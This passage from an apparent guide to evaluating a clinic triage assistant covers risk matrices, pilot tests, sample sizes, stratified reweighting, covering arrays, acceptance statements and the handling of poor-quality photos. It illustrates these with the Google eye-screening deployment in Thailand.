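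Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spill counts as negligible, which gives a medium risk, while the large one counts as at least marginal, which gives a high risk. But the small spills add up to

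1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week,

more than five times as much fuel as the leak with the higher rating.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the cause is geometric. A hazard that is half as severe and twice as frequent as another has the same risk, so on a chart of frequency against severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. A grid's cells have only horizontal and vertical edges, so they can't follow the curve. As a result, some points in a higher-rated cell have less risk than some points in a lower-rated one.

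A risk grid is least reliable when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, risk is severity times frequency, and a two-by-two grid divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 has a risk of 0.065, and the grid rates it medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.4 has a risk of 0.14, more than twice as much, but the grid rates it low. In this case, every hazard rated low has a greater risk than every hazard rated medium, so ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate than using the grid.

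Cox derived rules that prevent the worst of these errors. In a three-by-three grid, only one colouring satisfies them, in which cells in the lowest band of either scale are low risk, the cell in the highest band of both is high, and the rest are medium. A team that follows the rules must rate every failure in the lowest severity band as low risk, however often it happens, which is hard to justify for a variation as common as typos.

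A matrix can also fail to separate risks. One of Khlaaf's examples defines an "occasional" hazard as one with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The extra failures from typos, dialect, noise and photos each make up between 0.15% and 0.24% of all 100,000 contacts, so all four variations would be occasional. Scoring probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores doesn't help. Krisper points out that such scores only give an order, so a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2.

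Vatanpour and colleagues looked for these faults in their 12 infections, where severe infections tended to be rarer. Their low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. However, the matrix correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones, and it put risks in the wrong order only after they added invented data points that fitted the same pattern. They recommend still using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. A matrix could help the clinics with a first discussion of 50 candidate variations. The clinics have numbers for the five on their list, so they have little reason to convert those numbers into bands.

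### Pilot tests and ranges

The formula needs failure probabilities before anyone has run the full tests, and one option is to assume the worst. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a method for assessing benchmarks, BenchRisk, that gives every possible failure a starting likelihood of 1.0 and lowers it only where the benchmark's makers have taken measures against that failure. If the clinics started from 1.0, typos would score 30,000 and stammered speech 200. This ranking is mostly the same as the order by frequency, but it shows that stammered speech, with a severity weight of 1, could never rank first by total harm, however badly the assistant handled it.

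The early comparison, run as a small pilot test, gives better figures. The team takes 200 requests for each variation, submits each in plain and varied form, and counts the pairs in which only one answer is wrong. If 15 noisy calls get wrong advice where the quiet version gets correct advice, and 3 pairs go the other way, the added failure probability is

(15 − 3) ÷ 200 = 6 points.

Subtracting the 3 allows for answers that change by chance. Invented results for all five variations could look like this, with approximate 95% ranges and negative values set to zero:

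| Input variation | Wrong only in varied form | Wrong only in plain form | Added failure probability | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or blurred photos | 24 | 4 | 5 to 15 points | 300 to 900 |
| Loud background noise on calls | 15 | 3 | 2 to 10 points | 80 to 400 |
| Regional dialect in writing | 9 | 3 | 0 to 6.4 points | 0 to 380 |
| Typos | 3 | 2 | 0 to 2.7 points | 0 to 810 |
| Stammered speech | 44 | 4 | 14 to 26 points | 28 to 52 |

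Typos have by far the widest range of scores, because the clinics multiply any error in the estimate by 30,000. Krisper recommends working with such ranges instead of single scores. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range many thousands of times and calculates the risks each time. With these results, typos would rank above photos in about one draw in nine.

The ranges apply if the team chose the 200 requests at random from contacts with the variation. If testers picked difficult requests instead, they have to reweight the results to match the real mix before calculating the ranges.

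Ranges also protect against a trick that Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A provider that tests very little may observe no failures and report a risk of zero. But if 20 tests produce no wrong answers, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 14%. A clinic that ranks by the upper limit gives the provider a reason to test more.

The team should spend further pilot tests where they could change the decision to release the assistant. HSE's advice is similar: to focus on "the uncertainties that matter". Suppose the clinics will go live only if at most 3% of all contacts get wrong advice, or 3,000 a month. At the plain rate of 2% there would be 2,000 failures, and the five variations add 810 if they never overlap, which makes 2,810. The clinics can then raise one variation at a time to its upper limit:

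| Variation at its upper limit | Wrong advice a month |
|---|---|
| Typos | 3,470 |
| Regional dialect in writing | 3,010 |
| Loud background noise on calls | 2,970 |
| Dark or blurred photos | 2,910 |
| Stammered speech | 2,820 |

Only typos and dialect could each take the total over 3,000 on their own, and dialect only barely. The next tests should therefore go mainly to typos, although they rank fourth. Software can easily add typos to messages, so the team might run 3,000 pairs. If the proportions stay the same, the upper limit for typos falls to about 1.1 points, or 320 extra failures, and the total stays just below 3,000.

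Photos still come first for a full test and for repairs because they cause the most harm under the clinics' weights. Another small pilot on photos would narrow the range but probably wouldn't change what the clinics do next.

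## Turning the ranking into a test plan

The clinics' ranking puts poor photos first, then noisy calls, written dialect, typos and stammered speech. The team repairs and tests the variations in that order. The number of test cases for each variation depends mainly on the highest failure rate the clinics will accept, which should be lower for more severe failures. A more common variation counts for more in the overall failure rate, but its frequency hardly affects how many cases it needs. Showing that the assistant fails on fewer than 2% of stammered calls takes as many cases as showing the same for misspelled messages, although misspelled messages are 150 times as common.

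A variation at the top of the ranking may not be ready for a full test. The pilot suggested that 12% of poor photos lead to wrong advice, and the clinics can tell that this is too many without testing hundreds more. It is cheaper to improve how the assistant handles dark photos, repeat the pilot, and run the full test once the assistant has a fair chance of passing.

### Finding faults and estimating a rate

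Zhao compares the two purposes of testing to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly, while an examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble ordinary driving. To find faults, a clinic should likewise test the assistant on the noisiest calls and the strangest spellings. To estimate how often the assistant will fail in use, the clinic needs cases that represent its patients' calls and messages, most of which will be routine.

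Zhao allows the results of a fault hunt to count towards a failure rate, though they are not one themselves, if the team knows how likely it was to choose each case and corrects for that. A team can make this correction if it took every tenth noisy call and every hundredth quiet one, but not if a tester picked calls on a hunch. Every kind of contact must also have had some chance of being chosen, because no correction can supply results for contacts that nobody tested.

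The clinics should keep two separate sets of cases, because once the provider has used the difficult calls to repair the assistant, the assistant will probably do better on those calls than on new ones.

### Where test inputs come from

| Source | Realism | Cost | Privacy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded messages, calls and photos | High, but only for people who got through | Cheap to collect; clinicians still have to decide the right advice | Difficult, because they contain health information | Low |
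| Commissioned recordings and photos | Good for voices and cameras, weaker for fear and haste | Highest per case | Easier, because volunteers consent and can describe invented symptoms | Good |
| Synthetic variants | Depends on the method | Lowest | Few problems if the original isn't a patient's | Exact |

The largest published trial of recorded inputs is in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. It analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were wrong by a factor of about 10. According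 to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post about the trial, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replay is therefore better for comparing two versions of the clinic assistant than for deciding whether a rate near a threshold is above or below it. If a predicted rate of 2% is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the true rate could be 3% or 1.3%. OpenAI also replaced only one reply per conversation. If a new assistant asks a different question from the old one, the recording doesn't contain the caller's answer, so testing calls with several turns requires volunteers.

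A clinic without its own records could replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and their estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. That is accurate enough to find faults but much too coarse to decide whether to deploy.

Synthetic variants are the easiest to misuse. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work for testing models with edits that don't reproduce anything users do. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026; ESL is English as a second language) treats its heaviest level of typos as a stress test and warns that it may make essential information unrecoverable. If a clinician can't read the message either, a wrong answer from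 the assistant doesn't show that it handles misspellings poorly.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem when adding errors to questions about pictures. Its program never edited numbers, negations or words of direction, and its typing errors left the first and last letters of a word in place. Two people checked 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them. The clinics can protect "not" and "left" in the same way. But patients do sometimes leave out "not", and those messages belong in a separate test, where the right response may be to ask what the patient meant.

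Some originals also produce no usable variant. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrote test questions in different styles, notes that dropping these can leave too many easy questions in the set, so it weights the results to match the original mix of difficulty. The clinics should at least record which messages they drop.

Language models can also simulate whole patients, but imperfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not necessarily better simulators. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English,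 and the disparities widened with age. The clinics can use simulated patients to look for faults, but not to replace people from the groups that the assistant may serve worst.

### Sending the original and the variant

Synthetic and commissioned inputs can come in pairs, an original and its variant. If the assistant offers an appointment for "my arm has gone numb" but recommends rest for "my amr has gone nubm", the spelling is the likely cause, because the symptom and the right advice are the same. If the messages were unrelated, the assistant might do worse on the misspelled ones because they describe harder cases. The team needs to check that each variant still makes the same request as its original, as the email study did.

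A model's answer can also change by chance, even when the input stays the same. Wan and Wang tested two models on inputs in which both the picture and the question had been changed, then reran every failure and an equal number of matched successes. About 90% of the failures occurred again, and fewer than 1% of the successes became failures. Rerunning failures helps the clinics decide which ones to investigate. Failures that don't recur should still count toward the failure rate, because a patient who asks once sees only the first answer.

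Pairs measure the effect of a variation, whereas the decision to go live depends on the failure rate in the varied form.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that the assistant fails on a share p of noisy calls. It handles one randomly chosen call correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent calls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a run without failures is the value of p at which such a run would have a probability of only 5%:

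(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were any higher, so long a run of successes would be even less likely. To find the n that brings the bound below 2%, the team solves 0.98ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3.

It therefore needs 149 cases without a failure. Stricter limits take far more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
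| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Drug safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the bound is about 3 ÷ n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age band. The shortcut holds only for 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. In the calculation above, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence, and a 2% limit then requires 228 cases.

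The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions of use, so 149 successes on studio recordings put no bound on the failure rate in noisy calls. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, similarly requires evidence on failures to come from a stated operating distribution.

**When a failure occurs.** One failure in 149 cases raises the upper bound from 2% to 3.1%, so the assistant doesn't pass. The team could have planned a larger test that tolerates a few failures:

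| Failures allowed | Cases needed to rule out 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |

The clinics have to choose a row before they start testing. Suppose they run 149 cases, see one failure, and add 87 more to reach the second row. An assistant that fails 2% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all of the first 149 cases, and a 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing all 87 added cases. Its total chance of passing the test is 7.5%, although the clinics believe they have limited it to 5%.

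Good systems also often fail the smallest test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 149 cases without a failure only 47% of the time, but it passes the 386-case test 87% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, half the limit, the assistant needs a test of almost 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A provider that expects its system to be only slightly better than the limit should plan for a large test.

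Test cases from the same person may not give independent results. Suppose 30 people each make five noisy calls, and the assistant either understands a person's voice every time or never does. The 150 calls then contain only 30 independent results. If none fails, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%, not 2%. Real calls usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Five misspelled versions of each of 30 messages cause the same problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the equivalent warning about pages from one document and invoices from one supplier.

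The simplest fix is to use only one contact per patient. If that is impossible, the team can group the results by patient and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between patients. Each test should also start in a fresh session, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume independence only when nothing carries over from earlier tasks.

A stratum is a part of the user population or input space that the team samples and reports separately. Testing more strata raises the chance of missing a problem in at least one of them. If the assistant were just over the limit in five strata, and each test had a 5% chance of missing this, the chance that at least one test missed it would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. With five strata, each test gets 1%, which raises the smallest sample for each stratum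 from 149 to 228.

The clinics don't need the correction if they will go live only when all five strata pass, because an unacceptable stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. They do need it if they want to state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2% in every stratum they approve. Requiring all five to pass can also reject an acceptable assistant. One with a true rate of 0.5% in every stratum would pass all five tests of 149 cases each only 0.47⁵ ≈ 2% of the time.

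### Rare groups and reweighting

A simple random sample of 1,000 contacts would contain two stammering callers on average, since they make 0.2% of contacts. It would contain none with probability

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 13.5%.

To find 149 stammered calls this way, the clinics would have to go through about 74,500 contacts. It is far better to sample each stratum separately, taking as many cases as the test requires.

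The results then need reweighting, because the test set no longer has the same mix as the clinics' contacts. Let W be a stratum's share in the operational profile, n the number of cases tested in it, and f the number of failures. The overall failure rate is

R = W₁ × f₁/n₁ + W₂ × f₂/n₂ + …, with a term for every stratum.

Each contact must belong to exactly one stratum, or the formula will count it twice. The clinics could assign a misspelled message in dialect to dialect, and any written contact with a poor photo to poor photos. Suppose that a recount under these rules gives the shares below, and that 400 tests in each stratum give the failure rates that the pilot suggested:

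| Stratum | Share of contacts | Wrong advice in 400 tests | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other written contacts | 41.2% | 8 | 0.82% |
| Typos | 26.0% | 10 | 0.65% |
| Dialect | 5.8% | 20 | 0.29% |
| Poor photos | 2.0% | 48 | 0.24% |
| Quiet calls | 20.8% | 8 | 0.42% |
| Noisy calls | 4.0% | 32 | 0.32% |
| Stammered calls | 0.2% | 88 | 0.04% |

The assistant gave wrong advice in 214 of 2,800 tests, or 7.6%, but the reweighted rate is 2.8%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that a reweighted estimate is right on average however the team divides the tests among the strata, as long as it samples at random within each stratum and takes at least one case from each.

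The estimate is right on average, but it still has sampling error. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over all strata, where p is the failure rate in a stratum. Here that is 0.39 percentage points, so the upper 95% bound is about 2.8 + 1.645 × 0.39 = 3.4%. The clinics had decided to go live only if at most 3% of contacts get wrong advice, so this evidence isn't enough to go live.

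Neyman allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as possible for a given number of tests. It sets each stratum's number of cases in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), so large strata and those with uncertain outcomes get more. The formula in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) lacks the square root and would send too many cases to the strata with high failure rates. With 2,800 tests, Neyman allocation would assign 1,021 to other written contacts and 15 to stammered calls.

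Fifteen calls are enough for estimating the overall rate, because stammered speech contributes almost nothing to it, but they are too few to show whether the assistant is safe for people who stammer. The clinics therefore need a minimum number of tests for every stratum. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates test questions, gives each stratum the same minimum so that common cases don't crowd out rare ones. The clinics can set their minimum from the sample-size tables and divide the remaining tests by Neyman allocation.

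### The dispute over combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing uses a small set of cases, which *TestifAI* (2026) calls a covering array, to cover every pair of factor levels. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the method needs far fewer cases and finds defects just as well, provided the team has chosen its factors and levels well.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock objects that results from such sets are not valid without information on how often each case occurs. A covering array of animal photos would contain about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, regardless of how common each is in Germany. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this with a classifier of pedestrian photos whose developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets that weighted all combinations equally produced a clearly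 different figure. Sets that followed the frequency of each label came much closer, and modelling the dependencies between labels improved the result further.

The objection is correct for tests that estimate a failure rate. It applies much less to tests that look for faults, since a fault is worth knowing about even if an unusual case revealed it. The experiment compared accuracy figures and did not count the faults that each set exposed.

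Reweighting also answers part of the objection. As Wiesbrock's own report describes, the team assigns each combinatorial test to a stratum and weights the results by the strata's real shares. But a few dozen tests cover less than 1% of the 4,096 combinations in the clinics' six-factor example. The team would have to use broad strata with only a few tests in each, so the upper bound would be far too high to base a decision on.

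Wan and Wang provide evidence on how well covering arrays find faults. They combined five kinds of change to a picture with five kinds of change to a question, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that had passed every test with only the picture or only the question changed failed on at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. The 26% to 29% figure would concern a tester looking for faults. The 0.6% figure is closer to a failure rate, but it weights all 400 combinations equally, and no group of users produces them equally often.

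With 25 combined tests per question, the methods found these shares of the vulnerable questions:

| Order of testing | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 43% to 44% |
| Covering array | 53% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% to 68% |
| Combinations that had most often caused other models to fail | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than simply starting with the strongest changes. Testing only the strongest changes still missed some failures, because 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed on a milder one. The experiment used short questions about pictures and fairly small open models, so the percentages won't carry over to a clinic. Even so, the last row suggests keeping a record of the combinations that earlier versions failed on and trying those first on the next version, which takes little effort.

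When the clinics have no such record, a covering array is a reasonable way to start looking for faults. They should add the combinations they already suspect, such as dim light with camera shake, and leave the results out of the failure rate.

### Writing the acceptance statement

The clinics can model their acceptance statement on the one in Zhao's billing-support example. Besides the 2.5% limit on the upper bound, that statement specifies one version of the service and the customers, described by their operational profile. The unit is a single billing-dispute conversation. The failures that count include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the problem is solved. The decision holds for a limited period and only while changes stay within stated limits.

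The estimate of 1.8% and upper bound of 2.9% in the example could come from 12 failures in 670 conversations. The same failure rate in about 1,450 conversations would bring the bound just below 2.5%. The company can either improve the service or plan a new, larger test, but it can't keep adding conversations to the old test until the bound drops.

Each part of the statement prevents a misleading way of reporting the result. If the unit were missing, a provider could count every reply, so that ten harmless messages would dilute one bad conversation. A provider could also apply last year's result to this year's model if the statement didn't give the version. Zhao versions the marking rules separately, because a more lenient marker can lower the measured failure rate even if the service hasn't changed.

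### A one-page plan for the clinic assistant

For patients described by the current operational profile, the clinics accept this version of the assistant only if the 95% upper bound on wrong advice is below 3% of all contacts. Among patients who need an appointment, the 95% upper bound on serious failures (advice to stay at home) must also be below 2% in every stratum. The decision expires after six months, or sooner if the model, its instructions, the speech recogniser or the upload form changes.

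Before the full test, the provider works on how the model handles dark photos, background noise and long silences. The team then uses difficult cases and a covering array to look for faults, and repeats the pilot. It starts the full test only if the model is likely to pass, based on the new pilot results.

*Cases.* The team uses one contact per patient and draws it at random within the stratum.

| Stratum | Contacts for the overall rate | Appointment cases for the 2% limit | Serious failures allowed | Main source |
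|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other written contacts | 3,000 | 386 | 3 | Recorded |
| Typos | 2,100 | 386 | 3 | Recorded |
| Dialect | 650 | 386 | 3 | Recorded |
| Poor photos | 300 | 386 | 3 | Recorded, including rejected uploads |
| Quiet calls | 1,500 | 386 | 3 | Volunteers re-enacting recorded calls |
| Noisy calls | 450 | 386 | 3 | Volunteers re-enacting recorded calls |
| Stammered calls | 149 | 149 | 0 | Volunteers who stammer, two calls each |

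About a fifth of ordinary contacts come from people who need an appointment, and these contacts also count towards the 2% limit. The second column of cases therefore adds only about 1,100 to the 8,149 in the first. Clinicians would need about 310 hours to mark all the cases at two minutes each. Software could do the first marking if clinicians check a random sample of its decisions in every stratum.

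If the repairs halve the added failures from photos, noise and stammering, the overall rate should be about 2.5% and its upper bound about 2.8%. The chance of meeting the 3% limit is then a little over 80%. The team decides on each stratum separately at 95% confidence, without a Bonferroni correction, and records that the seven bounds may not all hold at once. If a stratum fails, its contacts go to staff, and the team recalculates the overall rate for the remaining contacts.

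The plan's weakest point is that the clinics may not find 149 volunteers who stammer. With 40 volunteers and no failures, the upper bound would be 7.2%, so stammered calls would stay with the receptionists.

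## Inputs left outside the tested range

Some variations will never be fully tested, and the assistant will fail its tests on others. For each of these, the clinics can ask the provider to improve the assistant, detect the input and request a better one, pass the case to a person, or declare the use unsupported. Under Goal RS2 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard, a team first tries to prevent a predictable failure through design. If it can't, it builds a fallback and documents how long people will need to invoke and use it.

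### Four options for a poor photo

In the pilot, 12% of dark or blurred photos led to wrong advice. At 2,000 such photos a month, that is 240 cases of wrong advice. The clinics assumed that in half of these cases, 120 a month, a patient who needs to be seen stays at home.

The provider could train the model on dim and blurred photos. If that halves the added failures, cases of wrong advice fall from 240 to 140 a month. But retraining takes time, the new version needs a new test, and training cannot restore a mole's edge that blur has erased from the photo.

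Asking for another photo is quick and easy, and it works well when the patient can fix the problem. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* (2025), the card for a service that reads identity documents, advises customers to give people guidance on taking good pictures. A message such as "Please stand by a window and hold the phone still" is more useful than "image rejected". Asking again doesn't help a patient whose hands shake, whose camera is scratched, or who lives alone and has a rash between the shoulder blades.

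A nurse doesn't need a photo to ask questions, look at the patient's record or book an appointment. Handling 1,300 poor photos a month at three minutes each would take nurses 65 hours. The clinics also have to limit how long a photo can wait, because one showing a spreading infection shouldn't stay in a queue all weekend.

Declaring a use unsupported is reasonable when people have another way to get what they need. The AWS card limits its service to US passports and driver's licences issued by US states, and says the service was not trained for Puerto Rican licences. A company using the service still has to decide what happens when a customer presents one. The clinics face the same problem if they only announce that they don't support dark photos, because patients will send them anyway. The upload form would have to recognise these photos and offer another route, which brings the clinics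 back to the second and third options.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

The best-known study of what happens when a system refuses poor photos comes from Thailand. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a system that identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

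Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used the system in 11 clinics. Over eight months, the researchers visited regularly, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. They found a tension between the photo quality the model required and the quality a clinic with few resources could produce.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard to keep its results accurate. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some of their images were blurred or had dark areas.

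Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

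These refusals kept the system from overlooking disease in poor pictures, but the patient left with an eye that nobody had assessed. Under the old arrangement, a specialist would have received the same picture and might have been able to read it. A patient who couldn't make the second trip could therefore be worse off under the new arrangement than under the slower one it replaced.

The researchers changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patients' medical records, and the clinics stopped referring these patients automatically. This spared some of them travel, missed work and worry. The change affected what happened after a rejection and left the standard for rejecting an image as it was. The clinics should make these two decisions separately,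 because a patient whose photo the assistant can't read can still get advice.

The nurses may sometimes have been wrong about the pictures. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an earlier comparison on Thai images, had experts review a sample on which local graders and the algorithm disagreed about whether an image was good enough to assess. The experts agreed with the algorithm 70.9% of the time. If a clinic lets staff overrule the check whenever a photo looks fine to them, some unusable photos will probably get through.

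### What refusal could cost the clinics

Suppose the upload form detects 1,300 of the 2,000 poor photos and asks those patients to try again. Of these, 60%, or 780, send a clear photo, and the other 520 give up. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 12% of the 700 poor photos that the form missed and on 2% of the 780 new ones, the total is

700 × 0.12 + 780 × 0.02 ≈ 100.

With the form, wrong advice falls from 240 to 100 cases a month, and the dangerous cases, in which patients are wrongly told to stay at home, fall from 120 to 50. A chart of wrong advice would leave out the 520 patients who gave up. If a fifth of them need an appointment, as in the clinics' contacts generally, 104 patients who need to be seen have received no advice. Adding the 50 wrongly told to stay at home brings the total to 154, compared with 120 before.

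The form reduces the number of patients who miss out only if at least a third of those 104 find another way to reach the clinic. A "Call me instead" button might achieve that. Zhao would have the assessor define in advance how abandoned contacts and transfers to a person count toward the outcome. If the clinics left these contacts out of the assistant's failure rate, they could lower it just by refusing more photos.

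### Errors of the input check

An input check is itself a classifier, so it makes two kinds of error. It rejects some good photos and accepts some bad ones. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* measured both in India, where field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras. The check accepted 91.2% of the images that were good enough to assess but rejected only 65.1% of those that weren't. At roughly these rates, the clinics' 10,000 photos a month would divide like this:

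| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photos | 7,280 | 720 | 8,000 |
| Poor photos | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,980 | 2,020 | 10,000 |

The check accepts 91% of good photos, but more than a third of the photos it rejects are good, because there are four times as many good photos as poor ones. If 40% of the 720 patients whose good photos it rejects also give up, another 288 patients who were not in the earlier calculation leave without advice, and about 58 of them need an appointment.

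The clinics can make the check stricter or more lenient, but either change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The right setting depends on what happens after a rejection. If a nurse looks at the photo within the hour, a false rejection takes three minutes of the nurse's time and the check can be strict. If the patient has to start again, a strict check may do more harm than accepting the photos it would have stopped.

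Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, show how far products differ on this trade-off by running eight commercial systems on about 200,000 past eye screenings in London. In the intended use, a system clears patients at low risk and sends everyone else to human graders, including those whose images it can't assess. Human graders had found the images ungradable in about 5,600 screenings. The published detection rates imply that the EyeArt system would have sent about 96% of these to a person, while MONA would have sent about 36% and cleared the rest. But EyeArt also flagged 40% of the patients who had no disease requiring referral, compared with 14% for MONA.

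#### Groups that the check excludes

The overall rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for some patients. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,000 good photos show dark skin, and that the check measures average brightness. A close-up of dark skin is darker than one of pale skin in the same light, so the check might reject 250 of these 1,000 photos and 470 of the other 7,000. The overall rate is still 720 in 8,000, or 9%, but the rate is 25% for patients with dark skin and under 7% for everyone else.

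Asking for another photo doesn't solve this problem, because a patient whose first photo was rejected for their skin colour will probably have the second rejected too, even in good light. If rejections were random, at a rate of 25%, the chance of two in a row would be only about 6%. The AWS card recommends that policies on permitted images be consistent across demographic groups. A single brightness limit meets the wording of that recommendation but still excludes one group more than others, so the clinics should have clinicians label which photos in a sample of rejections were usable, then compare the false rejections by group.

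Age made a large difference in a later deployment of Google's system. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Staff took up to three photos of each eye, and if none was usable they dilated the pupils with eye drops. Even so, the system classed 20.9% of the sampled images as ungradable, and expert graders classed 13.1% that way. The system rejected 947 images and the experts 596, so at least 351 of the system's rejections, or 37%, were images the experts could grade.

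The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. The experts also found more ungradable images among older patients, so the difference isn't just a fault in the system's check. Brant and colleagues suggest cloudiness in the eye and pupils that didn't open fully as possible causes. The system referred everyone with an ungradable image. The effect on the patient depended on the site, because an ophthalmologist examined every patient at the hospitals, whereas the diabetes clinics offered only the photo.

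In London, the products differed in which ethnic group they flagged more often. Among patients with no disease requiring referral, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black and 36% of white patients, while DRISTi flagged 38% of Black and 54% of white patients. These figures include both suspected disease and unreadable images, but a clinic still can't tell from one product's results which patients' images another product will reject.

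Having a person review a rejected input is better than rejecting it again, but people make mistakes too. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The specialists detected 84.8% of sight-threatening cases, and the system detected 91.4%. The study excluded patients whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph, so neither figure covers them. If the clinics send poor photos to nurses, they should also test the nurses' advice on those photos.

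### When to reopen the assessment

The clinics' decisions about excluded inputs rest on facts that can change. In Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, one of the lessons from the eye-screening system is that patients or surroundings may change after launch and affect performance unexpectedly. Some changes are easy to notice because somebody has to approve them:

| Change | Example at the clinics | What to check first |
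|---|---|---|
| User group | The group takes over a practice with many patients over 80 | Photo rejections and abandoned calls by age |
| Language | Patients start to write in Bengali | Typos and mixed-language messages in Bengali |
| Channel | Patients can send photos through a messaging app | The loss of detail when the app compresses photos |
| Device | A popular phone starts to brighten night photos automatically | Whether faint redness survives the processing |
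| Model version | The provider replaces the model that reads photos | All strata that include photos, and the input check |

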